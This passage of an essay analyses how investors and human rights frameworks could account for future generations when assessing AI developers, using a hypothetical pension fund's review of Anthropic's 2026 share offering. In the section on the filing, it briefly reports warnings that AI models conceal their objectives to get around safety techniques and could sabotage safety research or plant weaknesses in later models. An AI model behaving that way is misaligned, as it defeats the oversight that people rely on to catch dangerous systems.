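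The best-known representative is the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. A 2015 law requires the commissioner to act as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs and to encourage public bodies to take more account of the long term. The commissioner can give advice, carry out research, review public bodies' work and make recommendations.

Sophie Howe, who held the post, opposed a £1.6 billion extension of the M4 motorway and called it a "twentieth-century solution". The Welsh government later dropped the plan. The writer Roman Krznaric reports that people considered her opposition instrumental in that decision, but ministers were also worried about the cost, so it is hard to know how much difference she made.

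The commissioner's powers cover public bodies, not companies like Anthropic, and the drafters point out that the Welsh law gives representatives of future generations no way to seek a remedy for violations. Howe concentrated on subjects such as health care and the environment, where the living would benefit too. This was politically sensible, but future people most need a representative when their interests differ from those of the living.

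Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Hungary's ombudsman for future generations receives petitions and complaints from the public. Tunisia's 2014 constitution provided for a commission that the government would have to consult on draft laws, but the country replaced that constitution in 2022. A body meant to protect future generations is of limited use if politicians can abolish it before those generations are born.

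The example closest to business comes from the Philippines, where the Commission on Human Rights investigated the world's largest fossil fuel and cement companies. In its 2022 report, the commission found that they had wilfully obscured climate science and violated the rights of present and future generations. It couldn't order them to pay anything, but it examined what companies had done to people not yet born, which no court had done in the earlier climate cases. A similar body could investigate frontier AI developers.

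### What a company or fund could copy

Future Design, a movement in Japan, offers the easiest idea to copy. It runs citizens' assemblies in which some participants speak as present-day residents and others imagine that they live in the town in 2060. A pension fund could do the same before buying shares in an AI developer, by asking half of its committee to argue as people born in 2080. This would cost almost nothing and might raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask, although the participants would still be living people with pensions to protect.

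An outside representative would be more independent. A developer could ask a national human rights institution or a group of universities to choose someone for a fixed term. The developer could then give that person a budget, access to safety test results and the right to publish criticism. A chief executive who could choose and dismiss the representative would probably pick someone unlikely to challenge the company.

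The representative might also need the power to delay decisions. The political theorist Kristian Ekeli has proposed letting a minority of legislators delay a law and ask for further discussion if it may affect the rights of future generations. A developer could adapt this by letting, for example, any three of its nine directors postpone a model's release for 60 days. A delay is easier to justify than a permanent veto, because the majority can still go ahead once it has considered the objection.

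The drafters warn against treating children as "proxies" for future generations, which companies may be tempted to do by setting up a youth panel. A 16-year-old on a panel in 2026 will be 70 in 2080 and may have benefited from AI for decades before anything goes wrong. The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure calls youth quotas in parliament "sub-optimal" as a way to secure justice between generations that never meet, though she supports them for other reasons.

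Under all these arrangements, Sara can't correct anyone who speaks for her in 2026, whereas a client whose lawyer misrepresents them can complain or find another lawyer. If one representative claimed that she would want AI to cure diseases as soon as possible, and another that she would want developers to stop, a company could choose whichever suited it.

This is a good reason to limit what representatives claim to know. They can't say what music Sara will like or how she will vote, but they can ask whether she will have food, medical care and a government she can remove. They can also ask what evidence a company has that its decision won't take these away. This role is narrower than ordinary representation, but it is more useful than guessing her opinions.

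### Complaints before the harm occurs

The UN text asks businesses to provide a way for people to complain directly to them. People who believe a business is harming them or will harm them can complain without showing that the harm would violate a human right. The UN text notes that an intermediary acts for those affected in some complaint systems.

A developer could use these features to accept complaints on behalf of future people. An engineer might report that a model had learned to hide its behaviour during tests, or a scientist might object that the developer had studied only dangers likely to appear within five years. The developer would have to answer within a set time, and an independent reviewer could check the answer. This would work without anyone deciding whether unborn people have rights.

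It wouldn't meet all the UN's standards for a complaint system. People should know about the system and trust it, and the company should consult them when designing it. None of this is possible for Sara, but the system could still meet these standards for the people who complained on her behalf.

If a company ignored the complaint, the complainant might next go to a government office or a court. National offices already hear complaints about businesses under the OECD's standards for multinational enterprises. Under Maastricht Principle 30, states must let representatives of future generations bring cases to court, remove barriers such as high costs, and provide access to justice when a company in one country endangers people in another. If states did this, a representative of Bangladeshis born in 2080 could sue in Denmark or the United States.

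A court in Ontario has allowed something similar against a government. Seven young people challenged the province's climate targets, and Ontario argued that they couldn't sue on behalf of future generations. In 2020 the court disagreed and held that the seven met the test for suing in the public interest. That ruling did not decide whether future generations hold rights, so it shows that courts can hear from a representative without settling that question.

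### Why remedy fails after extinction

Under the Maastricht Principles, victims are entitled to restitution, compensation and satisfaction. Restitution means restoring people's ability to enjoy their rights, for instance by cleaning up polluted land. Compensation covers irreparable damage. Satisfaction includes the truth about what happened, a public apology and penalties for those responsible.

After a collapse, some of this might still be possible. Money in a developer's compensation fund could be worthless if the banks had failed, but Principle 35 also allows compensation in kind. Stores of seeds, medicines and technical manuals would probably help survivors more than money.

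Remedy would be harder to obtain under a permanent tyranny, because the people in power would control the courts. Developers could at least preserve records of what they built, which dangers they knew about and who approved each release. The drafters recommend a similar approach to radioactive waste, where records must outlast the organisations that created them. If Sara's generation ever regained its freedom, it could use the records to learn what had happened and perhaps how to undo it.

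Extinction would leave nobody to receive a remedy, and it would also remove much of the usual deterrent. A carmaker has a financial reason to fit good brakes because accident victims can sue it. A developer whose system killed everyone would never pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit after the event gives it no additional reason to be careful.

The UN text includes measures to prevent harm, such as injunctions, among the possible remedies. Only these could work against extinction, and a court would have to grant them before anyone knew for certain that the danger was real. Nobody would need to represent future generations to bring the case, because anyone alive could say that their own life was at risk.

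A representative would matter more in the case of the 2050 vote to give an AI system permanent power, because no voter would have a reason to object in court. Only someone acting for people like Sara could ask a judge to stop the handover while that was still possible.

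## How to rank harms when future people are counted

A fund that includes people like Sara in its human rights review still has to decide which harms to deal with first. Its staff might find that one company's software wrongly stops people's welfare payments, that another's could help a government crush dissent permanently, and that a third company is building models that could kill everyone. Whether counting future people changes the order depends on how the fund ranks harms and on whether it gives a harm less weight because it is far in the future.

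### The most severe harms come first

A business should address all its harms to human rights. If it can't address them all at once, the United Nations expects it to start with those that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to remedy. PRI gives investors similar advice about which companies to prioritise.

Severity depends on a harm's gravity (scale), the number of people it affects (scope) and any limits on restoring them to their earlier position (irremediability). A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone. Severity has no fixed threshold, because a business compares the harms it has found with each other.

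Scope can easily include future people. In its interpretive guide, the United Nations counts people who "will be affected" as well as those who already are, and gives the delayed effects of environmental harm as an example. The wording could refer only to living people who fall ill later, so it doesn't prove that people born in 2080 count, but it fits the broad reading of "potential impacts".

Irremediability is harder to apply, because its definition compares people's position before and after the harm. Sara was born into the tyranny, so she has no earlier position to return to. It makes more sense to ask whether anyone can still give her the freedom she is entitled to. Money counts as a remedy only if it can restore what people lost, so the regime couldn't make the harm remediable by paying her generously.

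### How much likelihood matters

The usual alternative is to rank harms by expected value, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of injuring 1,000 people then counts the same as a certainty of injuring ten.

In human rights due diligence, harms are ranked mainly by severity. The United Nations allows probability to affect the ranking in some circumstances, but low probability alone doesn't justify giving a severe harm lower priority.

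The OECD gives likelihood a larger role. Under its 2026 guidance on AI, businesses choose the most significant risks by both severity and likelihood. In its advice on company policies, the OECD also recommends that they set thresholds for low, medium and high levels of each. AusNCP, the Australian government office that promotes the OECD's standards, likewise expects a company's measures to be proportionate to both severity and likelihood.

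This difference matters most for unlikely catastrophes. Suppose a business scores severity and likelihood from one to three and multiplies the scores, a common method that the OECD doesn't prescribe. Human extinction might score three for severity and one for likelihood, giving three. A widespread error in welfare payments might score two and three, giving six, so the business would address the payment error first. The scale is also too crude for this purpose, because extinction can't score higher for severity than a factory fire that kills 50 people.

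### Discounting future lives

Discounting gives a benefit or harm less weight the later it occurs. At a yearly rate *r*, a harm *t* years from now counts as 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of the same harm today. The effect is small at first but becomes very large. Counting from 2026:

| Yearly rate | One death in 2080 counts as | One death in 2126 counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1/5 of a death today | 1/19 of a death today |
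| 5% | 1/14 | 1/132 |
| 7% | 1/39 | 1/868 |

By discounting future deaths at 5% a year, someone in 1926 could have decided that one death that year was worse than 131 deaths in 2026, but few people alive in 2026 would agree.

Principle 6(e)(iii) of the Maastricht Principles (Liebenberg et al.) prohibits "according less value to future lives and rights" than to those of people alive now, which it treats as discrimination. The prohibition covers discounting and other methods that give future people less weight.

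In their Commentary, Basson and colleagues argue that such discounting undermines the equal moral worth of all human beings. This is a good moral argument, but their legal evidence is weaker. They cite the Philippine, Colombian and German environmental cases, none of which was about a discount rate. The German court came closest with its concern for sharing burdens fairly over time, but a government could share them fairly or unfairly whether or not it used a discount rate.

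### Why money is different

It makes sense to discount money. If someone invests 1 million kroner at 3% a year after inflation, it will grow to about 19 million kroner in 100 years. A company that expects to pay 19 million kroner to clean up a site in 2126 can cover the bill by investing 1 million now. It can do this without treating anyone in 2126 as less important.

But it works only if somebody sets the money aside. If the company records the cost as 1 million kroner and spends that money on something else, people in 2126 will have to pay the whole bill. Under Principle 6(e)(ii), shifting the burden of present crises to future generations is itself discrimination.

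The distinction also no longer holds when a government puts a price on lives. If officials assign a dollar value to each death a regulation prevents and then discount the dollars, they have discounted the deaths too.

Eighteen young people in the United States made a similar complaint in court, arguing that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discriminated against children by discounting the future costs and benefits of its rules on greenhouse gases. According to their complaint, as the court summarised it in *G. B., et al. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency, et al* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), the agency had to use discount rates of 3% to 7%. The National Law Review describes their innovation as turning an ordinary economic premise, that a dollar today is generally worth more than a dollar tomorrow, into a civil rights problem.

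On 9 April 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the young people's case, according to ELR's *G.B. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The judges held that the young people had no standing to sue, partly because they had given no facts suggesting that bias against children motivated the policies, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

The ruling shows that Principle 6(e)(iii) is not the law in American courts, but it doesn't show that the principle is wrong. The court looked for a discriminatory motive, whereas the Maastricht Principles also prohibit indirect discrimination, which requires no such motive. The claimants were also alive, and someone suing for people born in 2080 would probably find it even harder to establish standing.

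### What rate to use for lives

Economists disagree about the right discount rate even for climate policy. Lawrence (2022), in *Justifying Representation of Future Generations and Nature*, notes that some have favoured rates of 8% or more. They argue that people generally prefer to have things sooner, and that an individual or all of humanity might not exist later. Others, such as Nicholas Stern, emphasise how much inaction would cost future generations. Lawrence reports that most economists support low rates for climate change.

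My preference for having things sooner is a reason to eat my cake today, but not to make someone else go hungry in 2080, because they don't share my preference for 2026 over 2080.

Another reason for discounting is that future people may be richer. An extra 1,000 kroner matters less to a rich person than a poor one, so this supports discounting money. It doesn't support discounting deaths or lost freedom, because killing a rich person is as bad as killing a poor one, and people with good incomes need their freedom just as much. If AI caused a collapse, later people would be poorer than we are, and the same reasoning would give their financial losses more weight than ours.

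The best reason to discount future lives is that the people may never exist. In his 2006 review for the British government, Stern allowed 0.1% a year for the chance that humanity wouldn't survive. At that rate, a death in 100 years still counts as about nine tenths of a death today. The rate shouldn't include the danger from AI, since a developer can't use a risk it creates as a reason to count its victims for less.

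Another argument for discounting lives at the same rate as money starts with a charity that can either save one life now for 1 million kroner or invest the money and save 19 lives at the same price each in 100 years. If all lives count equally, it should wait. But it would then face the same choice and should wait again, so it would never save anyone.

The argument assumes that the price of saving a life stays the same and that the opportunity to save it remains. Neither assumption suits AI. If a government takes permanent power in 2050, nobody in 2126 can pay to prevent it, however much the charity's investments have grown. The argument is a good reason not to postpone everything, but it doesn't show that people born later matter less.

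A fund should therefore count lives equally no matter when people are born, with at most a small reduction for the chance that future people won't exist for unrelated reasons. It can still discount money.

### Three invented harms

Suppose a fund's review of its AI shares finds three harms. All the figures are invented, and the birth rate is set high to keep the arithmetic simple.

- **A: extinction.** There is a 1% chance that an AI system suddenly kills all eight billion people alive.
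- **B: lasting loss of freedom.** There is a 2% chance that a government uses AI to end political freedom for its 200 million people. The regime lasts 200 years, and 10 million people are born under it each year.
- **C: a repairable harm.** An AI system has wrongly stopped welfare payments to 30 million people. The company can correct the records and pay them what they lost.

For B, the expected number of living victims is 2% of 200 million, which is 4 million. Over 200 years, 2 billion more people are born under the regime. Counting them raises the total to 2.2 billion, 2% of which is 44 million. If the fund discounts each later person by 3% for every year until their birth, the 2 billion count as about 330 million, and the expected number of victims falls to about 11 million.

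| Harm | Living people only | With people born later | With people born later discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: extinction | 80 million | 80 million | 80 million |
| B: lasting loss of freedom | 4 million | 44 million | About 11 million |
| C: repairable harm | 30 million | 30 million | 30 million |
| Order | A, C, B | A, B, C | A, C, B |

Extinction ranks first in every column. Its total doesn't rise when the fund counts future people, because the Maastricht definition excludes people who are never born because of extinction. Counting people born later changes only the order of B and C, and discounting them reverses that change. A much lower discount rate would also reverse it. At 0.5% a year, B falls to about 29 million, just below C.

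These totals treat death, tyranny and a missed payment as equally bad. Suppose the fund treats losing one's freedom for life as half as bad as dying, and a payment the company misses but later makes as a tenth as bad. B then falls to 2 million counting only the living, 22 million counting everyone, and about 5 million with discounting, while C falls to 3 million. C still comes before B if the fund ignores the unborn, but B now comes first even with a 3% discount. The weights for gravity can matter as much as the discount rate, and there is no obvious way to choose them.

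### Ranking the same harms by severity

Without the probabilities, the harms rank A, B, C. Extinction (A) is the gravest, affects the most people and can't be undone. The loss of freedom (B) is grave, and nobody can restore it to those who live and die under the regime. The missed payments (C) are serious for a poor family, but the company can repair most of the damage.

The severity ranking is the same if the fund ignores everyone born later, because B affects 200 million living people and C affects 30 million. In this example, future people change only the ranking by expected value. They would matter more under the severity rule if B began in a country of a million people. The fund might then rank B below C for scope unless it counted the people who would be born there over two centuries.

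Although C ranks last, it can't wait indefinitely. It has already happened, so a company that caused it has to provide a remedy, whereas A and B call for prevention. Delay can also make a harm harder to repair. The United Nations gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers, who may have to move away to find other jobs if the employer takes too long to reinstate them. A family that misses six months of welfare payments may lose its home. The staff who correct payment records are also unlikely to be the ones who test models for dangerous behaviour, so a large company can usually do both.

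Severity alone is a poor guide to ranking very unlikely harms. If the chance of extinction in A were one in a trillion, few people would want a fund to deal with it before a harm that 30 million people were already suffering. The best solution is for the fund to use likelihood first to exclude merely theoretical dangers, applying the tests for foreseeable risk, and then to rank the rest mainly by severity. If two harms are about equally severe, the fund can start with the more likely one.

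### Whether future people would outvote the living

Doubling the length of the tyranny to 400 years raises B's expected number to 84 million, which is higher than the number for extinction. The ranking therefore depends on how long such a regime would last, which nobody can predict.

Longer periods make the problem worse. Suppose there were a one-in-a-million chance that AI leads to a tyranny over all humanity that lasts a million years. With 130 million births a year, 130 trillion people would be born under it, so the expected number of victims would be 130 million. A fund that ranked harms this way would address this remote possibility before helping the 30 million people in C, and next year it could probably put them off again by positing an even longer tyranny.

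This is a mathematical version of Humphreys's worry about neglecting urgent responsibilities to the living. Discounting at 3% would cut the 130 million to about 12,000, which may explain some of discounting's appeal. But it does so by treating Sara as worth a fifth of someone alive today. The problem arises because the fund multiplied a tiny, unreliable probability by an enormous number, not because it counted Sara equally.

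Ranking by severity doesn't solve this, because scope also depends on how many people a harm affects. It can even be worse than ranking by expected value. If the chance of the million-year tyranny were one in a trillion, the expected number of people affected would fall to about 130, but a rule that ignored probability would still rank it above C. The entry test is again the best protection.

Liebenberg and colleagues set another limit in Principle 7(c). States must impose reasonable restrictions on activities that undermine future generations' rights, but the restrictions must not "impair or nullify" living people's enjoyment of human rights or place disproportionate burdens on disadvantaged groups. They must also rectify the vastly unequal control and use of resources by some living people.

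A government worried about losing control of AI could ban every AI system, including those that detect tuberculosis in clinics with no radiologist. That would endanger poor patients' right to health and probably break Principle 7(c). The government could instead make the rich companies that develop the most powerful models pay for independent safety tests.

Basson and colleagues cite a 2013 report by the UN Secretary-General to support the protection for disadvantaged groups. He wrote that the poorest and most vulnerable should not have to make sacrifices for humanity's long-term good, but also that the needs of the living don't always take priority. A rich company can therefore be asked to give up some profit for people born in 2080, but a patient who needs a diagnosis this year shouldn't have to go without one for their sake.

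Read literally, the first condition forbids too much, because almost any restriction impairs somebody's rights a little. A ban on a dangerous experiment, for example, limits scientific freedom. But Principle 3 lets states limit the rights of present and future generations where international law expressly permits it, so Principle 7(c) is better read as a ban on unjustified limits than on all limits.

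A government could also borrow to pay for protection, so that people in 2080 would share the cost. Basson and colleagues call it discrimination to leave large national debts to later generations, but they are criticising governments that deal with present crises unsustainably. A moderate loan that helps prevent a permanent tyranny would mostly benefit the people who repay it.

Principle 7(c) covers restrictions but not neglect, so it wouldn't apply to a fund that spent its whole human rights budget on studying extinction. The UN rule that a business should address all its harms would do more to help the 30 million people in C.

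### Whether benefits to future people can offset the risks to them

The UN rule against offsetting is easiest to apply when a company does harm in one place and good in another. A mining company that poisons a river can't make up for it by building a school. With AI, the same system might cure diseases for people born in 2080 and also put their freedom at risk, so it seems more like a vaccine. Governments approve vaccines that seriously injure a few people, because each person is safer with the vaccine than without it.

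Suppose the system in B would also prevent 100 million deaths over the 200 years if it didn't lead to tyranny. The chance of avoiding tyranny is 98%, so the system would save an expected 98 million lives, compared with an expected 44 million people losing their freedom. On expected value, the developer should go ahead.

Under the Guiding Principles, a company first has to try to prevent the harm, however large the benefit. This is sensible if another six months of work on an AI system would cut the chance of tyranny from 2% to 0.1% and still deliver nearly all the expected cures. The cures would justify the system but not the avoidable part of the risk, just as the lives a vaccine saves don't excuse its maker for running a dirty factory.

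The harder case is a risk that nobody can reduce further. Businesses have to respect human rights, but the United Nations leaves open whether they sometimes also have to promote them. A developer that helps to create a tyranny therefore infringes people's rights, while one that holds back a cure usually doesn't. This difference counts against release even when the expected benefits are greater.

Governments are in a different position because they have to fulfil the right to health as well as protect freedom, so they could reasonably weigh these rights against each other. It would therefore be better for a government to make this decision in public than for a developer that profits from the release to make it alone. Even a government couldn't ask Sara whether she would accept a 2% risk of tyranny for better medicine, so it should be slower to accept the risk for her than for a patient who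 can sign a consent form.

### Whether cost can override precaution

Basson and colleagues write that if a risk threatens human rights, "no economic cost-effective analysis can override" the need for preventive and precautionary action. They say others have confirmed this many times.

The three sources the drafters cite don't go that far. In its 2000 paper on precaution, the European Commission gave public health more weight than economic considerations, but it also expected officials to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The treaty on protecting the north-east Atlantic has a narrow rule against dumping ships and aircraft that contain substances likely to endanger human health. The drafters cite the preamble of the Convention on Biological Diversity to show that precaution doesn't *require* a cost-effectiveness analysis, but that doesn't mean such an analysis can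 never change the decision.

The kind of analysis also matters. A cost-benefit analysis compares a precaution's benefits with its cost. There is a strong case for limiting its use when a company's profits are weighed against people's lives. For example, Anthropic couldn't justify a serious danger to the public just by showing that the safety work would cost more than the compensation it expected to pay.

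But the claim can't be right for every burden. Cars threaten the right to life, but governments don't set a speed limit of 10 kilometres an hour, because that would make it much harder to reach hospitals, schools and jobs. The claim also doesn't resolve cases like Sunstein's, where a precaution that delays a medicine itself threatens rights.

A cost-effectiveness analysis has the more modest aim of finding the least expensive way to achieve a given level of protection. Suppose two safety programmes would each halve the chance of extinction in A, from 1% to 0.5%. One costs 10 billion kroner and the other 1 billion. Choosing the cheaper one gives future people the same protection and saves 9 billion kroner, or 300 kroner for each of the 30 million people who lost their welfare payments.

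## What changes for an investor in AI companies

Anthropic published its share filing on 26 October 2026, and the shares began trading on 19 November. Suppose that in those three and a half weeks the pension fund had two analysts, Mette and Jonas, each write a human rights review. They had the same documents and followed the same four UN steps, but Mette counted only people alive in 2026, while Jonas also counted people born later, including Sara.

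### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

Anthropic gave 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risk factors, according to Ortutay, compared with 38 of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put the section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. Despite this length, Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk, and thought Anthropic had played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

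Some of the warnings are specific. Nolan reports that Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A model with the wrong goals could therefore damage the work meant to catch it, or plant weaknesses in later models. Anthropic also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. It said its ability to measure how well the models' goals match its own "may decline as a result".

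Anthropic also warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. An investor would normally read this as a threat to the share price. Mette and Jonas should also read it as evidence that the harm would be irremediable, because survivors might never receive compensation.

Most of these warnings concern dangers that could kill people or escape control. But Anthropic also warned that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, and that authoritarian governments could use it to build surveillance states. People would survive both but might live under them for centuries, so Jonas's review could add most to these two warnings.

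Outside the filing, Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a one in ten chance of AI killing humanity by about 2036, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). If everyone died in 2036, roughly one victim in seven would have been born after the fund's review. The rest are already alive, so Mette would rate this danger almost exactly as Jonas would.

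### Where the money went and what control it bought

Earlier it was unclear how to classify a fund that buys shares in the offering itself, because its money may help to train the next model. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) reported that investors had paid about $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who were selling. So about 98% of the money financed the developer directly. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale.

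A fund that bought shares on the stock market the next morning gave Anthropic no money. It also paid more than the offer price, because the shares had closed their first day at $97, 17% higher, according to B.T.'s *Anthropics børsdebut udløser milliardgevinst til pensionskasse* (2026).

Buying shares in the offering therefore resembles the UN's example of a loan that pays for an eviction, so the fund is probably directly linked to any harm without having contributed to it. But a fund that buys in the offering has less excuse for a quick review than one that buys the shares from another investor.

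Public investors in Anthropic got very little control over the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the public could buy only Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. A single Class F share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, carries the other 50.1%. Anthropic warned that public shareholders will usually be unable to change the result, "regardless of how they vote".

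There are two exceptions. If most of the co-founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. A fund that expects to hold its shares for 20 years might see either happen, but it can't count on either.

The fund may have more influence through the courts. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated purpose that includes "the long-term benefit of humanity". Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, and Delaware law requires those in a listed company to hold at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2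 million, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares, which is a small holding for a pension fund.

Unlike the fund, neither Sara nor a representative could bring this kind of case, even though Sara might count as someone materially affected by Anthropic's conduct. The fund would probably lose, because Delaware judges rarely overturn a decision by well-informed directors with no personal stake in it. But threatening to sue might at least get the fund a serious answer to a letter.

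### The two reviews step by step

| Step | Mette: living people only | Jonas: the unborn as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms listed | Extinction, collapse, tyranny and everyday harms | The same, plus lasting arrangements that the living accept | Small |
| Time horizon | Until about 2120 | No fixed end | Small |
| Discounting | Today's children count in full throughout their lives | Everyone counts in full | Large if the fund ranks by expected value, none if by severity |
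| Evidence before buying | The developer can prevent disaster | People can also take back whatever they hand over | Large |
| Consultation | Staff, users, neighbours and experts | The same, plus someone to argue for the unborn | Small |
| Disclosure | Harms found and action taken | The same, plus how far ahead the fund looked | Small |
| When to decline | Grave danger, weak evidence and no influence | The same test, with more weight on lasting harm | None for Anthropic, large for a few other companies |

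Jonas's list of harms is only slightly longer than Mette's. Hers already includes permanent tyranny, because a child born in 2025 could live under it for most of a lifetime. She might leave out an arrangement that suits everyone alive but traps their successors, like the vote of 2050.

A less dramatic example is based on Anthropic's plans. Mowshowitz describes the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would do the work of improving AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Suppose it succeeds and everything goes well for 60 years. Engineers retire, and universities stop teaching subjects that only AI systems practise. Nobody is worse off while the systems work, but when they fail in 2090, people can't repair or replace them. Mette has some reason to worry about this for today's babies, who would be in their sixties, but Jonas has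 much more, because most people relying on the systems would have been born after the review.

The fund can remain responsible for harm that happens after it sells its stake. It may plan to hold Anthropic for five years, and since the company plans no dividends, the fund will make money only by selling at a higher price. Its financial interest ends with that sale. But if a model trained with the fund's money in 2027 led to a collapse in 2040, the fund couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that it had sold in 2031.

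So both analysts have to look well beyond the five-year holding period. Mette can stop at about 2120, when hardly anyone alive today will be left. Jonas has no stopping point, but nobody has useful evidence about AI in 2150, so he would end up reading the same studies as Mette. Both would benefit from worrying less about when a harm will occur and asking which decisions made during those five years nobody could reverse afterwards.

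In its pension accounts, the fund estimates what it will owe its 22-year-old member in 2080 and rightly discounts that sum. The danger is that somebody uses the same discount rate in the human rights review. This would be unfair to a living toddler as well as to Sara, so Mette should object too. If the fund ranks harms by expected value, discounting can change their order, as it did with harms B and C. Discounting plays no part if the fund ranks them mainly by severity.

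### What Anthropic would have to show before the fund buys

If the developer has to provide the evidence, and more of it as the danger grows, Mette should already ask for a lot, because the possible harms include extinction. She would want results from outside testers, an explanation of how Anthropic will notice dangerous behaviour that its models conceal, and a commitment not to release a model if Anthropic can't notice such behaviour.

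The evidence available in November was mixed. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic cautioned in its prospectus that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and stressed the need to keep releasing models to stay competitive. Mowshowitz concluded that the company would accept outside evaluators but wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. Amodei announced the six-week training delay only after the shares had started trading, so a fund that bought in the offering did so without knowing about it.

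Jonas would ask for all this and for evidence that people could later reverse what they had done. Suppose a ministry wants Claude to run its welfare payments. It could sign a ten-year contract, keep 200 trained caseworkers and practise handing the work back to them once a year. Or it could dismiss the caseworkers, delete the old system and sign a contract with no end date. If voters are happy with the second plan and the model is safe, Mette may not object. Jonas would, because people born in 2080 would inherit a system they never chose and couldn't easily leave.

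This is the biggest practical difference between the reviews. Anthropic only has to show what its contracts contain, who can switch a system off and how long people could manage without it. It doesn't have to predict life in 2080, and it could collect most of this information within a few weeks.

### Consultation, disclosure and the decision to decline

Mette would speak to Anthropic's staff and users, people living near its data centres, and independent experts. Jonas would also ask half the investment committee to argue as people born in 2080, or pay an outsider to do so. Even someone who plays this role well can only raise questions that a careful expert might have raised anyway. Jonas shouldn't leave the role to the fund's youngest members. Basson and colleagues write that the burden of representing future generations should not fall exclusively on children, and the same seems to apply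 to a 22-year-old trainee.

Liebenberg and colleagues require businesses to "disclose" but don't specify what. Jonas could add a page explaining how far ahead the fund looked, whether it discounted lives, and which lasting harms it left out for lack of evidence. Principle 23(d) makes states responsible for the disclosure of information that would help identify those responsible for harm to future generations. A fund could support this by depositing its review in a public archive, because Sara's generation can't use the review if the fund deletes it after ten years.

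Mette should not buy if the danger is grave and substantial, the company can't show that it has the danger under control, and the fund has no realistic way to influence the company. A small shareholder clearly has no such influence over Anthropic, but informed people disagree about whether the first two conditions are met. If Mette decides that they are, the danger to the eight billion people alive today is reason enough not to buy, and Jonas's review can't strengthen that decision. If she decides to buy because she thinks Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, Jonas can make the same argument.

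The reviews could lead to different decisions about a company that might never kill anyone. Imagine a firm that sells a country of a million people a system that detects any attempt to organise against the government. The government is popular, most citizens approve of the system, and the contract has no end date. Mette would object on behalf of the dissidents, but she might keep the shares and press for better privacy rules. Jonas would also count the people born in that country over the next two centuries, none of whom will have approved the system. If the firm refused to limit the contract, he would have a good reason not to invest.

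### Whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust represents future people

Anthropic could reply that it already has a body to look after the distant future. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets its trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. According to the filing, Anthropic wants the trustees to be independent, to have no financial stake in the company and to know about subjects such as AI safety and national security.

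The trustees have much more power than most representatives of future generations. They can dismiss directors, whereas the Welsh commissioner can only advise and criticise. Lichtenberg reports that the trustees' share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

But the trustees don't provide people born in 2080 with the meaningful and effective representation by independent and diverse bodies that they should have under Principle 22. Their task is to help balance Anthropic's goals as a public benefit corporation, and "the long-term benefit of humanity" can be read in many ways. A trustee could decide that faster medical progress would benefit humanity enough to justify a small risk of permanent tyranny. A human rights representative would have to insist that Anthropic reduce the risk first.

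The trust is also not fully independent. Shortly before the filing, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement wasn't public and the trustees choose their own successors for one-year terms. Choosing their own successors protects them from shareholders who want quick profits, but it also means that nobody outside the trust can replace a trustee who neglects the future. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

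In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Principle 22 asks for participation by disadvantaged groups, but all four trustees come from American institutions. The head of the charity will, however, know a lot about the countries where most of this century's children will be born.

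The trust's fifth seat was empty, and Anthropic could give it to someone with a written duty to argue for people not yet born. It could also publish the trust agreement and let that trustee demand a 60-day delay before a release. These steps wouldn't fully satisfy Principle 22, because it is a duty of states, which can't leave it to a company. But they would answer much of the criticism, and the fund could ask for them in a letter.

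### What other investors have done

The fund has few examples to follow. No major investor is known to have a policy that covers both AI and the human rights of future generations, though one could exist without attracting much attention. PKA bought early, and PFA stayed out because it considered the risk too great. GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves and is one of Anthropic's largest investors, planned to stay invested after the listing, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026).

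Norway's oil fund might seem the most likely to have one, because it invests the country's oil revenue for present and future generations. But its main task is to leave them money. Suppose that in 2080 the fund has made Norwegians rich, but an AI system that nobody can remove governs them. The fund would have done its financial job, although the people it saved for had lost their freedom. The fund also saves only for Norwegians, and not for future generations elsewhere, such as in Bangladesh.

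In 2016 Norway added a rule that allowed its oil fund to exclude companies responsible for unacceptable greenhouse gas emissions. Much of the damage from those emissions will fall on people not yet born, but Norway could adopt the rule without anyone proving that those people have rights. It could write a similar rule for companies that help to make a loss of human control irreversible. That rule would be harder to apply, because analysts can measure emissions in tons but have no comparable unit for loss of control.

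### Enforcement

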